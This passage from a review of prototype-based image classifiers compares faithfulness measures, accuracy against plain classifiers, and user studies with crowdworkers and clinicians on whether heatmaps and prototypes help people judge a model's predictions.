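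$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n - e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |b_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}$$

Suppose a prototype network gives an albatross 5 points for its beak and 3 for its wings. With only the beak visible, the beak gets 3 points, and with only the wings visible, the wings get 2. The scores drop by 2 and 1, so the first measure, cross-part conflation, is $3/8$, or 37.5%. If the beak still gets 4 points when it is blanked out, and the wings still get 2.5 when they are, the retained evidence is $6.5/8$, or 81%. If each region's evidence came only from its own pixels, conflation would be zero and retained evidence would be small.

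The researchers filled the missing pixels in 200 CUB photographs with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Across the three fills and the five part and prototype classifiers other than SOP, conflation ranged from 8% to 52%, and retained evidence from 62% to 108%. Retained evidence above 100% means that blanking a part increased the evidence credited to it. With the mean colour, ProtoPNet had 49% conflation and 84% retained evidence.

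Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the rest of the image supplies most of the evidence credited to a part. The figures for ProtoPNet fit this well, but those for ProtoViT do not. When removed regions were filled with the mean colour, ProtoViT retained 82.5% of its evidence without the part, yet removing the other parts changed its evidence by only 9.8%. One possible reason its scores changed little in either test is that a large share of each similarity score is nearly the same for every photograph. Neither the part nor its surroundings would explain that share.

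### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents leakage by encoding every part alone during both training and use. It works in four steps:

1. Separate the bird from the background and divide it into six parts, such as the head and the wings. The method learns these parts without annotations, together with 16 finer sub-parts that help to place them consistently.
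2. Pass each part through the vision transformer by itself. The position codes are shifted so that every part sits at the centre of the grid, which hides where it was in the photograph.
3. Pass each of the 15 possible pairs of parts through the last few layers together. Evidence that depends on two parts at once, such as a combination of head and wing patterns, is credited to the pair and leaves the terms of the single parts unchanged.
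4. Compare every part and pair with a learned prototype of each class, and add up the results.

For class $c$, part $k$ and the pair $(u,v)$ contribute

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\, w_k \big(\cos(f_k, P_{c,k}) - 1\big), \qquad z_c^{(uv)} = \frac{s'}{m} \big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

where $f$ is the feature vector of the part or pair, $P$ and $Q$ are the prototypes, $w_k$ is the part's share of the bird's area, $m$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and smaller otherwise. With positive scales, each term is therefore a penalty for an imperfect match, and the class with the smallest total penalty wins.

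For instance, if the scale is 50 and the head covers 20% of the bird, a cosine of 0.95 with the albatross prototype gives $50 \cdot 0.2 \cdot (-0.05) = -0.5$, and a cosine of 0.85 with the gull prototype gives −1.5. The head adds one point to the albatross's lead over the gull. The displayed explanation lists each part's lead over the average of the three closest rival classes, next to pictures of the same parts in training photographs.

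Conflation is exactly zero in this design. To check whether the claimed contributions are also informative, Tomczyk and colleagues removed each part from 200 CUB photographs and compared the effect with the part's claimed contribution. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer (a second table gives 0.90 for the full model) and at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. Some of this agreement follows from the design, since removing a part can change only its own term and those of the five pairs that include it. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model with full attention, the correlation was only 0.31, so isolation accounts for most of the advantage.

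However, low leakage alone did not make the explanations true. SOP had a conflation of only about 2%, but its claimed contributions had a correlation of 0.04 with the effects of removal.

Another test replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of a different class. On the fine-grained datasets, the evidence from the new part favoured the class of the image it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%, while the contributions of the other parts hardly changed. IsoPartFormer also passed a randomisation test, in which resetting its prototypes and fine-tuned layers reduced the correlation between the contributions before and after to zero. Its ordinary accuracy is close to that of the same model with full attention.

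The guarantee takes the division into parts as given, but IsoPartFormer finds the parts with features computed from the whole photograph, so the outline of a head can still carry information from elsewhere. The weight $w_k$ also depends on the sizes of the other parts. Within a part, the transformer is as opaque as any backbone, so it is still unclear what about the head produced a match.

### Consistency and stability

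Two further measures test whether a prototype keeps the same meaning. Consistency is high if a prototype covers the same body part in different photographs, and stability is high if it stays on that part when the photograph changes slightly. Tomczyk and colleagues report these scores on CUB, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Classifier | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5 | 54.6 |
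| ProtoPFormer | 23.4 | 68.0 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 70.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 |

Schlinge and colleagues used a similar measure of consistency on convolutional networks and found low values for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, although PIP-Net's was slightly higher than the others. PIP-Net did much worse on consistency than on purity, which is calculated from only the ten photographs that best match a prototype. A prototype may therefore match the same body part in those ten photographs but several different parts across the whole test set.

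Consistency measures where a prototype appears but not where its evidence comes from. Zhu and colleagues' network had the second-highest consistency in the table, yet it retained 86% of a part's evidence after the researchers replaced that part with the mean colour.

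## How much accuracy does built-in interpretability cost?

On photographs of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, the best prototype network of 2026 usually scores within two percentage points of a plain classifier, which is the same backbone with an ordinary final layer and no prototypes. On ImageNet, the prototype network scores between half a point and three points lower. Older designs tend to lose more accuracy.

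A fair comparison of networks with and without prototypes uses the same backbone, pretraining, image cropping, number of combined models and tuning effort. Each of these can change accuracy by more than the prototypes do. On the same three backbones, ProtoPNet scored 4 to 6 points higher on CUB when the photographs were cropped to the bird. Pretraining matters even more. When Zhu and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on a base-size vision transformer, it reached 78.9% on CUB with features from DINO and 88.2% with features from its successor DINOv2, which was pretrained on far more images.

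### The original comparison on cropped birds

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and plain classifiers on the same cropped and augmented CUB photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | Plain classifier | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
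| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, though it helped the two weakest backbones and hurt the four stronger ones. The most accurate ProtoPNet, built on DenseNet-121, scored 2.1 points below the most accurate plain network, a ResNet-34. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, single ProtoPNets came within 3 points of their plain counterparts.

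### Combining several networks

On full photographs, ProtoPNets with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 were 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accurate. Adding their class scores together raised accuracy to 80.8%, because the networks make partly different mistakes. If one network puts the wrong species ahead by 1 point and the other two each put the right species ahead by 2, the right species leads by 3 points in total.

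The sum is still a scoring sheet, since adding three weighted sums of similarities gives a longer weighted sum. But it has 6,000 similarities instead of 2,000, and 30 prototypes for each species instead of ten. The user also has to trust three backbones, and each photograph has to pass through all of them.

On cropped photographs, three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues compare with 85.1% for B-CNN, an older black-box design. This doesn't show that prototypes preserve accuracy, because plain classifiers can be combined too. A matched comparison would have compared the three ProtoPNets with three combined plain networks that had the same backbones.

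### Matched comparisons from 2026

Janusz and colleagues compare a plain classifier for each backbone with their own ProtoQuant and several earlier designs. DeiT-Small in the table is a small vision transformer.

| Backbone | Classifier | CUB | Dogs | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain | 84.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| | PIP-Net | 82.0 | – | 86.5 | – |
| | ProtoQuant | 82.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 95.4 |
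| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Plain | 88.4 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 97.1 |
| | PIP-Net | 84.3 | 80.8 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| | LucidPPN | 81.5 | 79.4 | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| | ProtoQuant | 87.6 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 97.0 |
| DeiT-Small | Plain | 86.9 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 96.4 |
| | ProtoViT | 85.4 | – | 91.8 | – |
| | ProtoPFormer | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 | – |
| | ProtoQuant | 86.9 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

Over these twelve combinations of backbone and dataset, ProtoQuant is on average a quarter of a point less accurate than the plain classifier. PIP-Net and LucidPPN lose much more on ConvNeXt-Tiny, especially on dog breeds, where they trail the plain classifier by 11 and 13 points. The figures for the earlier designs appear to come from other papers, so those models were probably trained differently from the plain classifiers.

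ImageNet is a harder test because it has 1,000 classes of very different objects. The next table also includes InfoDisent, another design that keeps the backbone frozen.

| Backbone | Plain | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

The plain ViT-B/16 in this table averages its patch tokens, as ProtoQuant requires. With the usual class token, its accuracy is 81.1%, which puts ProtoQuant about 0.9 points below it instead of 0.6.

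None of these comparisons includes medical images, although medicine is one of the main fields for which researchers recommend prototype networks. The loss of accuracy may well be larger there. Elhadri and colleagues point out that most backbones are designed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a scanned tissue slide can have billions. Shrinking such an image can erase details needed for the diagnosis. A plain classifier with the same backbone has this problem too, but a doctor would compare the prototype network with the best tool available.

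### Gains over a weak baseline

Results for OPAL, the design with fixed prototype axes, suggest that interpretability can improve accuracy. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL with nine convolutional backbones on five datasets and compared it each time with a plain classifier trained under the same protocol. OPAL matched or beat the plain classifier in 39 of the 45 comparisons. Its accuracy was 2.9 points higher on average and never more than 1.0 point lower.

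However, the plain classifiers in this study were weak. Its plain ResNet-50 scored 72.6% on CUB and 71.9% on cars, compared with 84.5% and 89.0% in Janusz and colleagues' table. With OPAL, the same backbone reached 80.8% and 84.3%, still below the plain scores in that table. The plain ConvNeXt-Base also did worse on both datasets than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that training for 30 epochs at one learning rate didn't suit every network.

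Most of OPAL's average gain comes from CUB, where it gained 4.5 points, and cars, where it gained 7.6. On flowers it gained only 0.4 points. Both studies report 92.8% for the plain ResNet-50 on flowers, and OPAL scored 92.7% with that backbone.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether a model appears to lose or gain accuracy. Both studies list PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny at 84.3% accuracy on CUB, which is 4.1 points below Janusz and colleagues' plain classifier but 0.1 points above Carretero and colleagues'.

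In an ablation, Carretero and colleagues removed parts of OPAL one at a time. Averaged over the five datasets, the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 88.8% and the full OPAL 90.3%. A version that kept the fixed axes but dropped the two components that tie each prototype to one place in the image scored 90.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from arranging the classes differently in the output space, which a classifier without localised explanations could also do. Adding the two components did not lower the average accuracy.

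### Comparisons among prototype networks

Two larger studies mainly compare prototype networks with each other. Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on the same ResNet-50, with 50 tuning trials for each dataset. They set aside images for choosing the settings, because choosing them on the test images inflates the results. The NICO dataset in the table has ten kinds of animals, and they split it so that the backgrounds differ between training and test images.

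| Classifier | CUB | Cars | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 82.6 | 90.0 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 85.8 | 91.4 |

Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool with a ResNet-50 at 85.5% on CUB, 18 points above its score in the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, who expected lower scores than in the original papers because they changed each design's training procedure. They also gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28. Their figures are useful for ranking the three designs under common conditions, but comparing them with a plain classifier from another study would greatly exaggerate how much accuracy prototypes lose.

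The comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues covers eleven datasets, seven fine-grained and four with general objects. The table gives ordinary accuracy, with each earlier network in its original form. ViT-g is a much larger vision transformer than ViT-B. STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

| Classifier | Backbone | Aircraft | Dogs | STL-10 | Mean of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 84.2 | 81.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
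| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.3 | 81.7 | 96.8 | 88.5 |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 86.1 | 83.8 | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 50.6 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 87.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | ViT-B | 91.0 | 88.1 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-B | 90.3 | 87.7 | 97.7 | 93.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | ViT-g | 91.5 | 90.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 |

IsoPartFormer has the highest mean accuracy only with the largest backbone. With ViT-B, it is 0.7 points behind Zhu and colleagues' network, which does not prevent leakage. PDiscoFormer's 50.6% accuracy on aircraft is probably due to poor settings rather than its design. Retraining it with isolated parts raised its accuracy to 84.7%, even though isolation can only remove information.

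Tomczyk and colleagues also compared IsoPartFormer with the same model under full attention to measure how much removing leakage reduces accuracy. With ViT-g, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CUB, 3.1 on aircraft and 1.7 on cars. With ViT-B, it fell by 1.5, 3.2 and 1.9 points. The full-attention model also classifies by parts and prototypes, so these losses are in addition to any caused by the prototypes themselves.

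### Where the accuracy is lost

Part of the loss comes from the bottleneck between the backbone and the class scores. Only the highest similarity for each prototype gets through, so the network cannot count parts or represent how they relate to each other, as Elhadri and colleagues note. In Carretero and colleagues' ablation on CUB, replacing the average of each feature map with its maximum lowered the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 84.2% to 79.6%. Making the maps compete at every cell as well lowered it to 54.6%. The full OPAL has both restrictions and still reached 85.6%, so a network can learn to work within the bottleneck if the rest of its design supports it.

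Projection may also reduce accuracy, because it moves the prototypes away from the positions optimized in training, and refitting the last layer may not fully make up for this. Zhu and colleagues' network and ProtoQuant avoid this loss by not using projection.

Using few prototypes also lowers accuracy. With a single prototype per class, OPAL scored 1.0 points below the plain classifier on average, while with three, five or ten it scored above it. ProtoQuant depends even more on having many prototypes. On CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reached 87.8% when every class could use the whole codebook, but only 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues restricted each class to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes. Fine-tuning after this pruning brought accuracy back to 86.1%, which is still 2.3 points below the plain classifier. The small loss in the matched comparison therefore applies only when each class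 can use the whole codebook, which makes the explanations long. Enlarging the codebook from 4,000 to 128,000 entries made little difference to accuracy.

A prototype network can also lose accuracy when its designers keep it from using context. Water behind a bird is evidence about its species, even if a user would prefer the network to ignore it. Lin and Wright penalised prototypes for responding to the background. Accuracy on CUB was highest, at 82.0%, when they tolerated a moderate share of such responses. Very strict limits lowered accuracy, which they attribute to losing useful features at the bird's outline. When Schlinge and colleagues pruned ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes, its accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

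Context within the object matters too. In IsoPartFormer, letting pairs of parts interact added 0.8 points on CUB overall, but 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs whose individual parts were most ambiguous. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that the missing background explains part of IsoPartFormer's deficit on general objects, such as the ships and aircraft in STL-10.

### Why strong pretrained features shrink the gap

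A prototype can only separate two species if the backbone gives their parts different feature vectors. A weak backbone spreads the evidence over many cells and channels, where a plain final layer can combine it but a maximum over cells cannot. Strong pretrained features group similar parts, so comparing them with a few prototype vectors loses less. For example, on ImageNet, InfoDisent lost 13 percentage points of accuracy with ResNet-50 but only 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 1.5 with ViT-B/16.

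The choice of prototype design also matters less with strong features. Zhu and colleagues trained six designs, each with three and with five prototypes per species. Accuracy on CUB ranged from 71.5% to 86.9% with DINO features, but only from 87.0% to 90.8% with DINOv2 features from a transformer of the same size. Strong features still needed fine-tuning. In Zhu and colleagues' own network, prototypes found by clustering frozen features gave 78.0%, and fine-tuning raised this to 91.0%.

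Strong features can raise a prototype network's accuracy without improving its explanations. With DINOv2 features, the original ProtoPNet reached 88% accuracy but scored about 1 out of 100 for consistency, which measures whether a prototype covers the same body part in different photographs. A vision transformer can put enough information about the whole bird into each token for almost any prototype to classify well. Some of the accuracy that prototype networks have regained may therefore depend on this leakage, which makes their explanations misleading.

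### Training and tuning as costs

Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype networks take longer to train than black boxes, are less stable and often process images more slowly. Many need several training stages and loss terms that are carefully rebalanced for each dataset. Two training runs can also produce different prototypes, so a retrained network may give different explanations even if its accuracy is unchanged.

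Newer designs have reduced this burden. OPAL needs only one training stage, and Carretero and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets and backbones. ProtoQuant's frozen backbone cut the time per epoch on CUB from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds, although these times exclude training the classifier it starts from. Zhu and colleagues needed one epoch to find the prototypes and five to adapt the features. IsoPartFormer moves some of the computation to inference, because it encodes six parts separately and then up to 15 pairs, where a plain transformer needs one pass.

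Tuning effort also affects the accuracy figures. Researchers who tune a prototype network for weeks but train the plain classifier once with default settings will understate the accuracy lost by using prototypes. They will overstate the loss if they run an older prototype network with its published settings on a new dataset, as may have happened with PDiscoFormer on aircraft.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

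Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations do not require sacrificing accuracy, and Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL outperforms its non-interpretable counterparts. Elhadri and colleagues, by contrast, say that uncompetitive accuracy is one reason people are less likely to use prototype networks than black boxes.

The disagreement is partly about which period's designs are considered and partly about which classifier they are compared with. The survey collects problems reported in papers published up to 2025 and does not measure the accuracy gap itself. Its judgement fits the matched figures for designs of that period, in which PIP-Net and LucidPPN are less accurate than a well-trained ConvNeXt-Tiny on every dataset. ProtoQuant shows that a prototype network need not lose much accuracy. But a hospital or company compares a prototype network with the strongest classifier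 it can get, which may use a backbone that has no prototype version yet.

The claim that no trade-off is necessary is therefore close to true for fine-grained photographs, if the backbone is strong and the explanation can be long. The claim is weaker for explanations that are short or free of leakage, which people have most reason to want. For these, the measured losses are mostly between 1 and 3 points. Losses of this size can still matter, since ProtoQuant's drop from 88.4% to 86.1% on CUB, with ten prototypes per class, means a fifth more errors.

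The choice of baseline would also matter for Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. PIP-Net meets that condition on CUB when compared with one published ConvNeXt-Tiny but falls 4 points short of another. A regulator would have to specify how well the black box must be trained for the comparison to be valid.

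## Do heatmaps and prototypes help people judge a model?

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the network's calculation, so they cannot show whether people can use it. Studies with people measure whether they like or trust an explanation, can predict the network's output from it, notice the network's errors, or make better decisions when given the explanation. Results can differ from one measure to another. For example, a radiologist may like a heatmap and still accept a wrong diagnosis because the heatmap looks convincing.

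Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found that the maps improved people's performance, but many found no effect or harm. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer, than when it was about the image, such as naming the object. The maps usually helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right, and with tasks about the AI only when it was wrong. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference, and scores on automated tests usually did not match how well people did.

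### Grad-CAM's first user studies

Grad-CAM's developers ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one, 43 workers looked at maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and said which one each map showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed version of Grad-CAM, and 44.4% of the time with guided backpropagation alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Grad-CAM made the class easier to recognise, but workers still got almost four in ten maps wrong.

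In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. A rating of 0 meant no difference, and 2 meant that VGG-16, the more accurate network, was clearly better. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could tell the more accurate network from the other without seeing either make a mistake. But guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomized, and it still did nearly as well, so the workers may have partly judged how clean the maps looked.

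The way a map is drawn also affects such judgements. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured an object in a photograph. One group saw heatmaps, another contour lines, and a third masks that showed or hid each pixel. Each person judged 60 maps, each drawn at nine different settings. When a map overlapped well with the object, people accepted more of the heatmaps and contour drawings than of the masks, apparently because they could disregard the fainter areas. They were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. The task had no right answer about the network, so these results concern only plausibility.

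### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks, in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 in total. It covered Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and its heatmap is a built-in explanation because it shows that evidence.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task. The table shows the results on CUB.

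| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right class of four, network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The gap between the first two columns shows how well they told correct predictions from wrong ones. It was about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. The order depends on the images, so this does not establish that prototypes are better than heatmaps for noticing errors. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's gap was 16 points and BagNet's was less than 2.

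In the distinction task, participants did best with Grad-CAM, but only when the network was right. When it was wrong, they found the correct class 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, hardly better than guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks in this condition. They also asked participants which class the network had predicted. With BagNet, participants answered correctly only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though the task should be easy because BagNet predicts the class with the most strongly activated heatmap.

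Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. However, their study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The results show that the explanations often failed to help people notice errors, but they don't show how many people would have believed the same predictions without explanations.

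ProtoTree's poor result probably came from its matches between patches. Its similarity scores correlated at only 0.06 with people's own ratings of the same pairs, so patches that the network scored as similar often did not look alike to people. Confusion about decision trees was not the cause, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly.

Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. To switch to a network without them, they required an average accuracy gain of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Short or leak-free prototype explanations tend to reduce accuracy by less than this, 1 to 3 points on fine-grained photographs. But the explanations participants had just used had helped them little, and they rated their own understanding lower after seeing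 their scores.

### A study with different questions

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE's design. HIVE covered only two prototype networks on one dataset, and it relied on finely graded ratings, which people may interpret differently. It also hid the similarity scores that the networks use to decide and displayed prototypes as rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the network responded to the background.

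Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the most active area exactly and asked Mechanical Turk workers three simpler questions: whether the prototype shows a relevant part of the object, whether the matching area in the new photograph shows the same thing, and which class the network chose. The study covered six prototype networks trained on birds, cars and a small selection of cats and dogs from ImageNet. The table shows four of the networks.

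| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The first two columns record opinions, based on 1,304 and 1,984 comparisons, so they have no chance level. A clear prototype can still match something that looks different, and people accepted even the best network's matches less than half the time, which supports HIVE's finding about similarity.

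The workers in this study had to predict what the network would answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is right. They also had more information than HIVE's participants, who picked the right class with ProtoPNet only 54.5% of the time, so the last column doesn't necessarily contradict HIVE. The workers saw the ten most similar prototypes, each with its relative similarity and class number. Often they could find the answer by checking which number appeared most often near the top, without looking at the pictures. Chance accuracy varied with the number of classes among the ten prototypes.

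Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes alone led the network to the same decision as its full set. On CUB, just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions met this condition. The 96% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can follow a decision from a few prototypes when those few are enough to produce it, but not that they would notice a wrong decision or a match between a bird's head and a patch of leaves.

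### A pilot study from November 2026

Tomczyk and colleagues followed HIVE's approach in a pilot study with 33 participants for IsoPartFormer, their classifier that encodes each part of a bird separately. Participants chose the true class from four candidates and also predicted the network's choice, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | True class | Network's choice | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
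|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 2.95 | 2.32 |

IsoPartFormer came first in both tasks, and its users' confidence was the best guide to whether their answers were right. With PDiscoFormer, people were slightly more confident when wrong than when right. But Tomczyk and colleagues call only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer significant (p = 0.02).

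The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, three from each participant. IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM would then be 43 correct answers against 40. Even if all 99 answers were independent, each percentage would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take more than 4,000 answers per method. The pilot therefore gives no evidence on whether IsoPartFormer's explanations are more useful than Grad-CAM's. The same applies to the near tie between Grad-CAM and ProtoViT.

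With all four methods, participants did better when the network was right, getting 30% to 57% of answers correct. The network seems to have been wrong in about half the trials. If so, participants found the true class in those trials only about a quarter of the time, as often as they would by guessing.

### Clinicians reading with explanations

People who have never studied birds may be poor stand-ins for experts who use a classifier in their own field. Trials with clinicians come closer to real use, but most are small. The most informative trials compare clinicians working with no AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. Without the prediction-only condition, nobody can tell how much of an improvement comes from the explanation.

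Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, did not include that condition. They built a prototype network for EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity that help intensive care units detect seizures. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six patterns, once with the network's help and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, compared with about 17% for guessing, and every participant improved. But the screen showed a similar prototype next to a bar chart of the network's predictions, so the participants may have just followed the bar chart. Also, experts largely agreed on the recordings used, and five of the 13 people invited did not complete the study.

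In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype network with nine radiologists. The radiologists judged 120 lesions, half of them malignant, and could then revise their answers after seeing the network's risk estimate and matching prototypes. Accuracy in telling benign from malignant rose on average by 7.5 percentage points for three radiologists with at most two years of experience, and by 2.5 points for three senior radiologists, two of whom did not improve.

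The effect on biopsies was mostly favourable. Six of the nine radiologists recommended biopsies for fewer benign lesions, and two for more. The two radiologists with only one year of experience also missed fewer cancers. One of them recommended biopsies for 86.7% of the malignant lesions, up from 73.3%. In an additional test, Yan and colleagues showed the risk estimate without prototypes. They report that the radiologists did better with both, which is evidence that the prototypes themselves helped.

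A newer trial with all three conditions found little benefit from the explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each estimated fetal age for 65 ultrasound images per condition. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the network's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw prototypes and heatmaps. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the explanations came last.

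The explanations raised participants' confidence by a tiny but statistically significant amount, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Trust in the network did not rise, and some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who they would be. One participant's rate of agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% once explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. By the end, the group was less willing to use such algorithms in practice than at the start.

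Results for heatmaps are mixed too. In the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, saliency maps helped radiologists find lung lesions. But Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which saliency methods located abnormalities in medical images less well than networks built for that purpose. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested a version of BagNet with six ophthalmologists, some of them authors of the study, who looked for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the condition with explanations, up to 12 boxes marked the regions with the strongest evidence. The study reports that screening was faster and more accurate with the model.

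For clinical AI tools in general, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Trust is a poor measure of how well people judge a model, because more trust is good only if the model deserves it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Clinicians' opinions of prototypes can still reveal weaknesses. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated ProtoPNet prototypes for breast tomosynthesis (3D mammography). They found the benign prototypes more clinically meaningful than the malignant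 ones, which matter more for detecting cancer.

### When explanations mislead

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. *Proto-Caps* describes a trial in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a network's prediction alone, with added scores for the nodule's attributes, or with both the scores and prototypes of those attributes. The explanations made correct diagnoses more likely when the network was right, but tended to make wrong diagnoses more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why the wrong explanations were persuasive too.

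The effect of a persuasive explanation therefore depends on how often the network is right. Suppose explanations change 10 of every 100 diagnoses from wrong to right when the network is correct, and 20 of every 100 from right to wrong when it is incorrect. If the network is correct for 90% of patients, explanations correct 9 diagnoses per 100 patients and make 2 wrong. If it is correct for 60%, they correct 6 and make 8 wrong. A trial that uses mostly easy cases would show a benefit even if explanations did more harm than good on harder ones.

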